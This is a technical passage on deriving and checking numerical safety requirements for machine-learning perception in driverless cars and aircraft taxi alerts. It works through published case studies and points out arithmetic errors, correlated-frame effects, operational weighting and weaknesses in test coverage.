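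The guard works with any driving model that exposes its "scene signals", the information about the surroundings that the rules require. Relying on the driving model for these signals can undermine the guard's independence. If the model misses a pedestrian and the guard uses that model's description of the scene, the guard will not brake for the pedestrian. To support an ASIL argument, the guard would need its own sensors and obstacle detection.

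With such independent inputs, a team could still allocate many requirements outside an end-to-end model:

| Requirement | Conventional part that can meet it |
|---|---|
| Drive only inside the ODD | A map check, with separate rain and light sensors |
| Keep speed, steering and braking within limits | A guard on the command interface |
| Brake for an obstacle directly ahead | A programmed detector with its own radar or lidar |
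| Deliver each new path on time | A timer that starts the fallback if a path is late |
| Reverse only if the space behind is clear | Rear distance sensors that can block the command |
| Stop safely if the model fails | A separate fallback controller |

The 2017 advice seems too strict if it rules out every end-to-end model, since these requirements do not depend on the network's internal structure. But conventional parts cannot meet some requirements, such as predicting that a person at the kerb will cross, or giving way correctly at an unmarked junction. In a modular system, the team could assign the first of these to a prediction component and test it there. With an end-to-end model, the team can only state such requirements for the whole model's behaviour, situation by situation. In a vehicle without a driver, some of them will have ASIL D.

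## Deriving error limits from a vehicle-level safety target

Some requirements stay with the learned component no matter how the team allocates the rest, and its developers need a numerical error limit for each one. To compare a miss rate such as 4% with an hourly safety target, the team must first work out which errors lead to harm and how often they do.

Most images contain nobody the car could hit, and a miss in one image rarely matters if the detector finds the person in the next. A derivation of error limits has to quantify both facts. Dividing the target by the number of images ignores them and treats every error as harmful. A camera that takes 20 images a second takes 72,000 an hour, so a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour would allow about one error in 7 trillion images, and no perception network comes close to that.

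Few papers derive a learned component's error limits from a vehicle-level safety target. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the literature and finds little work that traces requirements from the whole system down to the learned component. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this gap from an earlier safety-case template. The template includes the claims that an automated vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but nothing in it connects the two numbers.

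### From hours to encounters to images

Salay and colleagues connect such numbers using what they call hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in that scenario. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left while another vehicle approaches. If the detector misses that vehicle over several images, the car may turn into its path. Engineers have to use analysis and experiments to establish which sequences are long enough to cause this.

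They put an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divide it among the patterns. For each pattern, they then set separate limits on how often the scenario occurs, how often the error sequence occurs and how often a crash follows. The last step turns the limit on the sequence into limits on errors in single images. In simplified form, the first part of the calculation is:

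harm per hour = encounters per hour × probability that detection fails in an encounter × probability of harm after such a failure

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driverless car has to brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours and that half of all failed detections end in a collision. A target of 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour then allows detection to fail in 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, or one in five million. That limit is still very strict, but it applies to a whole encounter, in which the detector has many images to find the pedestrian.

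### An aircraft approaching a sign

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the step from encounters to images for an aircraft and gives enough of the working for others to recompute it. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a network detects No Entry signs. If the software confirms a sign, it warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area.

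The budget for missed signs follows from three steps:

1. The pilots remain responsible for seeing the sign, so a failure of the alert has only minor severity. Aviation guidance allows such failures at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole, divides this allowance among the possible causes. Missed signs get 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.
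3. An average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or 2 in 10,000.

Pai states the final limit per flight in some places and per taxi operation in others. Halving the budget for two signs makes sense only if the result applies to each sign, so "per taxi operation" is correct if the aircraft passes one sign each time it taxis.

The network has 12 images to detect the sign. Pai takes this number from an earlier study, but it can be roughly reproduced from the other published figures. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images at about ten a second.

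The software confirms the sign if at least k of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the probability of too few detections is

P(not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(12 − i), summing i from 0 to k − 1

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. (Pai uses an equivalent sum over misses, but its last exponent should be n − i instead of n − 1.) For k = 1 the formula reduces to p¹², since the software fails only if the network misses the sign in every image. Setting the formula equal to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and solving for p gives the permitted miss rate.

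The table does this for several values of k. Its last column gives the chance of confirming a sign that isn't there, assuming the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images. The 5% rate is invented, because Pai's calculation covers only approaches to a real sign.

| Detections needed (k) | Permitted miss rate per image | False confirmation in 12 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 in 51 |
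| 5 | 0.17 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 1 in 2 million |
| 12 | 0.000017 | practically never |

With k = 1, a network that misses the sign in almost half of its images would meet the budget, but the crew would probably start ignoring alerts because so many would be false. A higher k reduces false alerts but requires a network that misses the sign less often. Changing k lowers the risk of one hazard and raises the risk of the other, as changing the confidence threshold does in emergency braking.

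Pai requires six detections, for which the exact limit on the miss rate is 0.124, and sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. This means a recall of at least 0.9 on a test set. At a miss rate of 0.1, the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The margin is useful because Pai estimates that reliably distinguishing a miss rate of 0.1 from 0.124 takes tens of thousands of independent images.

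Pai also limits the share of misses in each set of 12 images to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. This requirement needs correcting before anyone reuses it. Three misses already exceed the limit, and a network with the permitted miss rate of 0.1 would produce three or more in about 11% of approaches, even though the software still confirms the sign with up to six misses. If applied to every approach, the limit would reject a network that meets all the other requirements.

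Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues first analyzed this system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution, required five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. For those values, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget per sign. Pai also corrects their fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. The revised tree lists it as a malfunction, because an alert can be missing while every part of the system is running.

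The calculation assumes that the camera works, the data arrive intact and in order, and no other object resembles the sign. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without limits on false detections.

### A car that has to stay in its lane

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attempt the whole derivation from a vehicle-level safety target to error limits, for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A network detects the lane markings, a tracker calculates the car's position between them, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h).

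| Level | Requirement | Failure budget |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay inside the safe drivable area | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | No error above 0.66 m in the lateral position for more than 143 frames in a row | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | No extrapolation of the markings for longer than 0.94 seconds | None given |
| Lane detector | Fewer than 94 frames in a row without a detection | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, no unit given |
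| Network | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 | None given |

A centred car has 0.95 metres between its side and the lane marking, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. The frame rate isn't stated, but 94 frames in 0.94 seconds means 100 frames a second. At that rate, the perception system may be badly wrong for up to 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. The third row covers cases where the tracker fills gaps by extending markings detected earlier.

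Shahbeigi and colleagues also propose a template for requirements on learned components. A conventional requirement might be that the detector shall output the lane positions when markings are visible. They consider this insufficient for a network because it doesn't specify how accurate the positions must be, over how many images, or how often the network may fail. Their template has a slot for each of these. The entries in the right-hand column are illustrative and based on the figures above.

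| Slot | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Context | Dry highway in daylight |
| Condition | Lane markings are visible |
| Metric | Lateral error of the detected lane |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | Shall not exceed 0.66 m |
| Number of inputs | For more than 143 frames in a row |
| Probability of failure | Below a stated rate per hour |
| Confidence | How sure the team must be that the requirement holds |

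They leave the last slot to later work. The slot for the number of inputs is the most useful addition, because limiting errors on single images is a very different requirement from limiting errors over runs of images.

The context slot refers to a partial operational domain, a subset of the ODD. The team starts with one domain, for example a highway in sunshine, and derives the performance requirements for it. It then varies one attribute at a time, such as rain instead of sun, and adds each new domain to a tree until the domains cover every part of the ODD that affects the network. Road surface quality belongs in the tree because it affects lane detection, while air temperature may not. The team records the attributes it leaves out so an assessor can compare the tree with the full ODD. Each requirement on the network then comes with a list of the domains in which it must hold.

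### Testing the lane-centring arithmetic

If the detector reports nothing in a share p of frames, and frames are independent, then a given sequence of 94 frames contains no detection with probability p⁹⁴. Setting this equal to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives p = 0.798, the published limit for the network. This share includes frames with no marking to detect, because the tracker has to extrapolate in those too.

The calculation's figure of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the probability that one particular sequence of 94 frames contains no detections, but the safety budget is per hour. The car processes 360,000 frames an hour, and a run without detections can begin at almost any of them. The expected number of such runs is 360,000 × (1 − 0.798) × 0.798⁹⁴, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. The factor (1 − 0.798) is the chance that the frame before the run contained a detection, and including it ensures that each run counts once. The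 result is about 9,000 times the perception system's whole budget of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

If 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is meant as an hourly budget, as the figures above it are, the limit should be 0.705. This reading reduces the permitted number of runs by a factor of about 70,000 but hardly changes the limit, because multiplying 94 independent probabilities makes the result so sensitive to p that almost any target gives a similar limit. A network that detects nothing in 70% of frames would pass under either reading, which suggests that the limit depends mostly on the independence assumption.

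For wrong detections, Shahbeigi and colleagues do allow for some dependence between frames. They assume that the error probability grows by 5% from one frame to the next and that the failure probability over 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They obtain an initial error rate of 0.027, or an accuracy of 0.973. The paper doesn't give the formula, but the same initial rate results from multiplying 143 error rates, each 5% higher than the last, and setting the product equal to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

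Those rates exceed 1 after about 75 frames, which is impossible for a probability. If the growth stops at 1, the same calculation permits an initial error rate of about 0.24. The figure of 0.973 therefore looks cautious only because the later "probabilities" are too large. An increase of 5% is also very small, since a network with a 2.7% error rate still has only a 2.8% chance of being wrong in the frame after an error.

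They finally require an accuracy of 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors as 0.973. They say they balanced the derived figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" and call 0.889 a practical lower bound. They don't quantify any mitigation, however, so an assessor can't trace 0.889 back to the vehicle's target. A lower figure could be reasonable, because a tracker that rejects implausible jumps, for example, would make some errors harmless. But it would be better to give the tracker its own requirement, stating the share of errors it must correct, and recalculate the network's limit from that.

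Recall and precision raise a similar difficulty. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they explored combinations of errors that satisfy both limits, 0.798 for frames without a detection and 0.027 for errors. Those limits alone would allow a recall of 0.88 or a precision of 0.87. Missing markings in 2% of frames and reporting false ones in 0.1% would give almost exactly the published 0.910 and 0.995, but Shahbeigi and colleagues give no reason for such a split. If markings are visible in every frame, a network that barely meets both published values is wrong in about 9.5% of frames. Its accuracy of about 0.905 satisfies the limit of 0.889 but violates the derived limit of 0.973.

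Finally, they limit the mean squared error of correct detections to 0.66 metres. Mean squared error is measured in square metres, and a limit of 0.66 m² would allow a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the vehicle can tolerate. The limit should be 0.66² = 0.44 m², but even that would not rule out a long run of large errors, because it applies to an average over many images.

The case study is short and leaves the full derivations to later papers, which may resolve some of these points. Its chain of requirements is still a good model because it shows an assessor where each number is supposed to come from, but the numbers are not ready for use in another project.

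### Why neighbouring images fail together

Both derivations treat images as more independent than they are. At 100 frames a second, the car in the lane-centring example moves only 31 centimetres between frames, so if worn paint, glare or a wet surface hides the marking in one frame, it almost certainly does so in the next. The network does not use earlier images, so it usually makes the same mistake on nearly identical ones. Its errors are therefore correlated across frames, much as two networks' errors are correlated when both tend to miss the same pedestrians.

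Dependence between misses can greatly change the aircraft result without changing the average miss rate. In each row of the following table, the network misses the sign in 10% of images overall, as Pai's requirement allows, and the software needs six detections in 12 images. The software may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000.

| How the misses are distributed | Missed signs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently over all images | 0.5 |
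| One approach in 100 has low sun and a miss rate of 60%; the others have 9.5% | 67 |
| All 12 images of an approach succeed or fail together | 1,000 |

The second row shows an ordinary triggering condition. Low sun affects only 1% of approaches, but it raises the number of missed signs to more than 30 times the budget. A test set of unrelated photographs would give a recall of 0.9 in all three cases.

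Dependence between errors does the most harm when a rule relies on some images to correct others. If the software needed a detection in all 12 images, a single miss would cause a failure, so misses clustered in a few approaches would cause fewer failures than the same number spread over many. Under Pai's rule, dependence affects false detections in the same way as misses. An advertisement that resembles a No Entry sign will probably cause false detections in most of the 12 images, so requiring six detections protects the crew much less than the earlier table indicates.

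Pai states that the images are not independent, but defends the calculation because it only sets requirements and doesn't verify them. Random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so Pai concludes that the derived requirements are the minimum needed and meet the budget by construction. However, they are guaranteed to meet the budget only if the misses are independent. With a miss rate of 0.1 and strongly dependent misses, the system exceeds its budget by a factor of up to 500.

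The defence does contain a good practical rule, though. Pai requires verification on real, dependent data against every requirement, including the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. A network that passes the image-level test but fails on low-sun approaches would then fail verification. The limit per sign has to be the binding one, and the limit per image is a target for developers during training.

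The effect on lane-centring is larger still, because the runs are longer. Take a network with the derived accuracy of 0.973 and assume, for simplicity, that all of its errors are missed markings. After each error, let the next frame also be wrong with probability q. An average run of errors then lasts 1 / (1 − q) frames, and the number of runs of at least 94 frames per hour is

360,000 × 0.027 × (1 − q) × q⁹³

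| Average run of errors | Runs of 94 frames or more |
|---|---|
| About 1 frame (independent) | Practically none |
| 5 frames (0.05 seconds) | One in 530,000 hours |
| 10 frames (0.1 seconds) | One in 19 hours |
| 20 frames (0.2 seconds) | Four an hour |

The perception budget allows one failure in about 200 million hours. An average run of errors lasting 0.1 seconds corresponds to 3 metres of missing paint, which is not unusual. A safe lane detector and one that is far too unreliable can therefore have the same accuracy. Real roads may be worse than this simple model, which assumes a run is equally likely to end at every frame. For example, a newly resurfaced road can have no markings for several hundred metres.

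Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some failures are certain to persist until someone fixes them. They conclude that developers have to eliminate such failures, and that any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and restarts the safety process. This rule is sensible, but a network with millions of possible inputs will always have some reproducible failures. The team therefore needs to decide in advance which of them last long enough to matter, which it can do by setting a limit on run length.

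For a pedestrian detector, the safest method is to count encounters. The team can record complete approaches to pedestrians, run the detector and tracker on each, and count the approaches in which the system would have detected the person too late. Different approaches share conditions such as weather, so they aren't fully independent, but they are far more independent than neighbouring images. The team can then measure how long the detector's misses last and use this to choose a realistic error limit per image.

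### Weighting errors by how often they occur

The mix of situations in the test data also affects the measured error rate, and it often differs from the mix on the road because developers collect a balanced data set to teach the network rare cases as well as common ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, correct for this with an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

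λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the probability of a wrong answer in cell i, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into that cell, and λ is the probability of a wrong answer in use. Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it have the same correct answer. Zhao and colleagues estimate λᵢ by testing many slight variations of the inputs in a cell, so the result also reflects how easily small disturbances cause wrong answers.

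The weighting can raise or lower the estimate. In a simple example with points on a square, the average over all cells was 0.0030 and the weighted average was 0.0049, because the errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were most common. For handwritten digits, the weighting reduced the estimate from 0.107 to 0.037. A team using the unweighted average could therefore have accepted the first network too easily or rejected the second without good reason.

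An example with invented numbers applies this to the pedestrian detector.

| Situation | Share of encounters | Pedestrians missed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Rain or dusk | 15% | 6% | 0.9% |
| Unlit road at night | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

The contributions add up to the same 4% as before. On a test set with equal numbers of pedestrians from each situation, the detector would miss 12.7%. Unlit roads account for 5% of encounters but more than a third of the misses. If the team excluded unlit roads from the ODD, the average miss rate over the remaining encounters would fall to 2.6%.

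The method depends on knowing the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues estimate it from the available data, which works only if the data represent actual use, and they acknowledge that the data often don't. Photographs also have too many pixels to test every cell. For the digits, they compressed each image to eight numbers and tested only the most common cells. Leaving out the rare cells is a weakness for safety because the rarest situations may be the most dangerous.

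A later paper by Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, connects this estimate to a target for the whole system. They use HAZOP to identify hazards and a fault tree to allocate failure probabilities to the parts, then adjust the allocation until it is achievable. For an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables, they wanted to base the target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but found that such data may be lacking. Without such data, the top-down calculation has no target to start from. Vehicle developers have far more accident data, but they still have to decide how much safer than a human driver the vehicle should be.

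Pai calculates the limit that a network must meet, while the weighted estimate from Dong and colleagues predicts what an existing network will achieve. A team needs both, in the same unit, to compare them. However, weighting does not solve the problem of neighbouring images, because Dong and colleagues also assume that successive inputs are independent. In the low-sun example, correct weighting of the two kinds of approach gives an accurate miss rate of 10%, but that figure does not show that the misses are concentrated in a few approaches.

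The team can expose that concentration by keeping a separate limit for each situation. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, estimates a failure rate and its uncertainty for each combination, and weights the rates by how often each combination occurs. New observations from the road change only the estimates for the situations in which they may have been made. When applied to an object detector trained on driving images, this method revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden.

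The partial domains of Shahbeigi and colleagues could serve as the situations, so that each requirement has a matching estimate. In the aircraft example, a separate limit of 0.1 for low sun would reject a network that misses 60% of those images. Herd and colleagues still treat the results within a situation as interchangeable trials with a roughly constant failure rate, so here too a team should count one result per encounter instead of one per image.

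Setting a separate limit for each situation also accounts for differences in harm. If a miss on an unlit road is twice as likely to end in a collision as one in daylight, because the driver cannot see the pedestrian well either, the permitted miss rate there must be half the daylight rate to keep the risk per encounter the same. Weighting by usage alone would instead favor a stricter limit in daylight, because far more encounters happen there than on unlit roads.

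## Writing requirements on performance, robustness and data

To train a network to meet an error limit such as "at most 10% of images missed", or to check that it does, developers and testers need to know what counts as a correct output, in which conditions the limit applies, and which images to use. Under the amended clause 6.4.1ML, the team answers these questions in two documents. The partial specification contains whatever people can state as a rule, and the data set requirements control the examples from which the network learns the rest.

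### Rules for a network without a full specification

The basic form of a partial specification is a precondition and a postcondition. If F is the function that the network should carry out and I is an input, then

for every I: if I satisfies the precondition, then I and F(I) together satisfy the postcondition

Burton writes requirements in much the same way, as assumptions about the input and guarantees about the output. For a pedestrian detector, the precondition might be that the radar has measured the distance to the object. The postcondition might be the height rule from the fallback pattern, that anything the detector reports as a pedestrian is less than 2.4 metres tall. A tester can check this with arithmetic. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, an object that is 200 pixels tall in the image and 15 metres away is 200 × 15 / 1,000 = 3 metres tall, so it is not a pedestrian.

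The height rule allows either answer for every object under 2.4 metres. Salay and Czarnecki therefore require the strongest partial specification the team can find, so that as little as possible depends on training.

For a component that answers yes or no, they distinguish two kinds of condition:

- A necessary condition C: if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies C. The height rule is an example.
- A sufficient condition C: if I satisfies C, then F(I) = yes. Their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright.

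A necessary condition reveals false detections and a sufficient condition reveals missed ones, but neither reveals every error. For example, a person in a wheelchair does not satisfy the sufficient condition, so a network can fail to detect her without violating that condition.

An invariant requires that a change g to the input I not change the output of the model F, so F(g(I)) = F(I). For example, shifting an image one pixel to the right or adding light snow should not change the classification of a pedestrian. An equivariant requires the output to change in a known way, g′, so F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). For example, shifting an image ten pixels to the right should shift the detector's box by the same amount.

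Invariants need limits on how much the image can change, because enough snow will hide any pedestrian. They also have to suit the object. Mirroring an image is harmless for most pedestrians but reverses the lettering on a stop sign. A network that never detects a pedestrian satisfies every invariant, so the team always needs an accuracy requirement as well.

Developers can use these rules before testing. With a program that adds realistic snow, they can turn each labelled image into a second one that needs no new labelling. They can also choose a type of network that follows the rule by design, as convolutional networks largely do for shifted images, or add a term to the loss function that penalises breaking the rule. Salay and Czarnecki make the last two options process requirements, to be followed as far as possible.

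### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki also write their sufficient condition in formal logic:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

In words, the object contains two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, and the parts are connected. Writing the rule this way makes it easier to review, because a careful reader can see, for instance, that the formula does not require the head to be attached or the person to be standing.

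But a program can't apply the formula to an array of pixels until somebody defines "leg", and a leg under a long coat is about as hard to specify as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, because the rule defines one unspecifiable concept in terms of others. They suggest a more visual language, such as a deformable part model, which represents the body as a frame of movable parts that people can inspect. Such a model still learns partly from examples, so it only reduces the problem.

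Some rules largely avoid the problem. The height rule refers to something sensors can measure, and a tester can check an invariant by comparing two outputs without defining a pedestrian. The problem affects sufficient conditions most, and those are the rules that would expose misses. For a driverless vehicle, whose worst hazard is a missed pedestrian, the partial specification will therefore probably support only a small part of the safety argument. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also found in their survey that it is still hard to say when a partial specification is enough. The rest of the argument depends on measured performance and on the data.

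### From a missed stop sign to a data set

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the safety requirements on a model into performance (how well it does the task) and robustness (the conditions under which it must keep doing so). It divides data requirements into relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses the same divisions for a network that finds traffic signs on British roads.

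The derivation starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no figure. It combines this number with the expected number of stop signs in that distance to get a permitted probability of missing one sign. It then uses the frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs and the braking distance to set a limit on frames.

| Label | Requirement |
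|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames in which it is within 80 m |
| SR2 | Where there is no stop sign, correctly report none in more than 99% of frames |
| SR3 | Place stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position |
| MLR1 (performance) | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| MLR2 (robustness) | Meet MLR1 over the listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign |
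| DR1 (relevance) | Use images sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera |
| DR2 (relevance) | Use only road signs found on UK roads |
| DR3 (accuracy) | Draw each box around the entire sign, even if something hides part of it |
| DR4 (balance) | Include an equal number of samples of every sign in the UK regulations |
| DR5 (completeness) | Include samples of each viable combination of the listed conditions |

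An assessor can follow this chain from top to bottom. But it can support a safety case only if any network that meets the lower requirements also meets the higher ones, and here that is often not guaranteed.

Two of the safety requirements need clearer wording before anyone refines them. SR1 gives a distance but no speed. A car that takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² can stop within 80 metres from about 74 km/h. On a country road with a 60 mph (97 km/h) limit, it needs about 133 metres. In the original wording of SR2, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". A developer could read this as banning only false detections with a confidence score above 99%, which would allow any number of less confident ones.

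### Why a mean average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee SR1

A detector's recall and precision depend on its confidence threshold. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, counting precision as zero at levels the detector never reaches. Mean average precision is the mean of average precision over several classes or several definitions of a correct box.

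Suppose one detector finds 90% of stop signs with no false detections and misses the rest at every threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it meets MLR1, but it violates SR1, which requires 95%. Another detector finds every sign, but one in ten of its detections is false at every level of recall. Its average precision is also 0.90, although its hazards are very different. The score also averages over all thresholds, while the car will use only one.

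The connection to SR3 is weaker still. Evaluations usually compare the predicted box with the labelled one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A stop sign 0.75 metres wide, filmed from 80 metres away by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is 9.4 pixels wide in the image. A box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall has an IoU of 0.82, which counts as correct under the common threshold of 0.5. If the software estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign at 72 metres, an error of almost 8 metres. Keeping the error within 1.2 metres would require an IoU of about 0.97.

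By contrast, a small sideways error can reduce the IoU to zero. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by 10 pixels does not overlap the sign at all, although the error is only 0.8 metres.

Hawkins acknowledges that the team has to justify the threshold in MLR1, and suggests showing that any box that fails the overlap limit also fails the 1.2-metre limit. This is the wrong way round, because the team needs to know that any box that *passes* the overlap limit also passes the 1.2-metre limit. Neither statement holds in the example.

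The simplest fix is to stop using the composite score as a safety requirement and instead set separate limits at the threshold the car will use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) does this for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator.

| Subject | Limit in SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Misses | At most 7% within 50 m |
| Repeated misses | In 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian within 80 m is missed in more than one |
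| False detections | At most 0.1% per image within 80 m |
| Position | Within 50 cm of the true position |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second |

The limit on repeated misses is stricter than the 7% limit on individual misses. If misses were independent, a network that missed 7% of pedestrians would miss two or more times in about 4% of five-image sequences, but SMIRK's requirements allow this in only 1%. To meet that limit, the network could miss no more than about 3.3% of pedestrians. A developer who trained only to the 7% limit would discover late that the network had too many repeated misses.

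For position, the team can split SR3 between the detector and the object database. In Hawkins's architecture, the detector outputs boxes in pixels, and the separate database estimates the positions of objects. The detector could therefore have a limit in pixels and the database a limit in metres, with a calculation linking the two at each distance.

If the car has to steer around an object, the team can also compensate for inaccurate boxes by enlarging them. *Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022) proves that if every predicted box has an IoU of at least α with the labelled box, multiplying its width and height by (2 − α)/α always makes it cover the labelled box. This factor is 1.22 for α = 0.9 but 3 for α = 0.5, and a car that triples every box will often brake for people who are not in its way. A safety margin in the path planner reduces the factor needed. For example,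 if α = 0.5 and the planner keeps 0.5 metres clear on each side of a box 1 metre wide, the factor for the width falls from 3 to 2.

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) had earlier proposed enlarging boxes in this way, by a factor measured on the training data. That factor is smaller, but it protects only if new images resemble the training images. Neither method helps when the network misses an object completely.

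### What a 1% false-detection rate allows

Hawkins does not state a frame rate. At 30 frames a second, the 1% error rate that SR2 allows would mean a false detection in about one frame every 3 seconds, or 1,080 frames an hour, on roads without stop signs.

The car would not brake for every one of these false detections, because the decision software combines several frames. But false detections tend to come in runs, as they would with the advertisement beside the taxiway. If each run lasts 2 seconds, or 60 frames, SR2 would permit 18 runs an hour, and each could cause the car to brake in front of following traffic for a stop sign that does not exist.

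SR2 should therefore limit false stop-sign detections after the frames have been combined, per hour or per 1,000 miles, as the original limit on missed signs does. The team can then check it on recordings of ordinary driving. A second source of information also helps. SMIRK uses its network only if the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, so most false detections have no effect. For stop signs, Hawkins mentions using the car's GPS position to judge how likely a sign is. The software would still need a rule for temporary signs at roadworks, which no map shows.

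SR2 also lacks support in the data requirements. DR1 to DR5 do not require images without signs, or images of the trees and advertising boards that Hawkins names as possible causes of false detections. A team could meet all five and still have almost no data to test SR2 on. SMIRK's data requirements do include negative examples.

### More combinations than images

MLR2 and DR5 refer to six conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage have three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants the conditions represented for all classes of sign, and the data set has 43 classes, so there are 74,304 cases to cover. The set contains about 52,000 images, fewer than one per case, even before the team sets aside a fifth of them for internal testing.

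One image per case would be too few anyway. To show a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 independent images if there are no misses, and more if there are any.

| Cases to test | Number | Images at 59 each |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations, all 43 classes | 74,304 | 4.4 million |
| All combinations, stop signs only | 1,728 | 102,000 |
| Stop signs with at most two conditions away from normal | 109 | 6,400 |

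The second row is already a fair reading of MLR2, since the safety requirements concern only stop signs. Moving from the second row to the third requires an argument that the team can leave out the other combinations.

The word "viable" in DR5 allows impossible combinations to be excluded, but this may not reduce the number much. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 ways in which a camera image can deteriorate, in five groups. In the group for wear and use, applying known dependencies, such as scratches that occur together with obstructions, cut 144 combinations to 108. The other four groups did not shrink. The five lists of combinations have 252 rows in total, but combining one row from each gives about 80 million situations. The paper leaves the choice of the most critical situations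 to future work.

Another option is pairwise testing, in which every pair of levels occurs in at least one test. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes using this method to reduce 2,430 possible scenarios to 25. Those 25 cannot cover every pair, because six pedestrian appearances and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. A team should use a program to count the covered pairs before claiming pairwise coverage. Even a correct pairwise set can leave out combinations of three conditions. On the advice of domain experts, Hawkins added some of these combinations to the verification data, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

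A team can also estimate which of the remaining combinations are worth testing. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested networks with one or two disturbances at a time, such as blur and brightness, and trained a second model on the results to predict the combined effect of three or four. On five image and text classification tasks, the error in predicted average robustness stayed below 7%, and the method needed 60 to 80% fewer runs of the network. An average can hide one very bad combination, so these predictions are better for choosing tests than for replacing them. The team could test the 109 simpler cases directly, then add the combinations that either the experts or the predictions identify.

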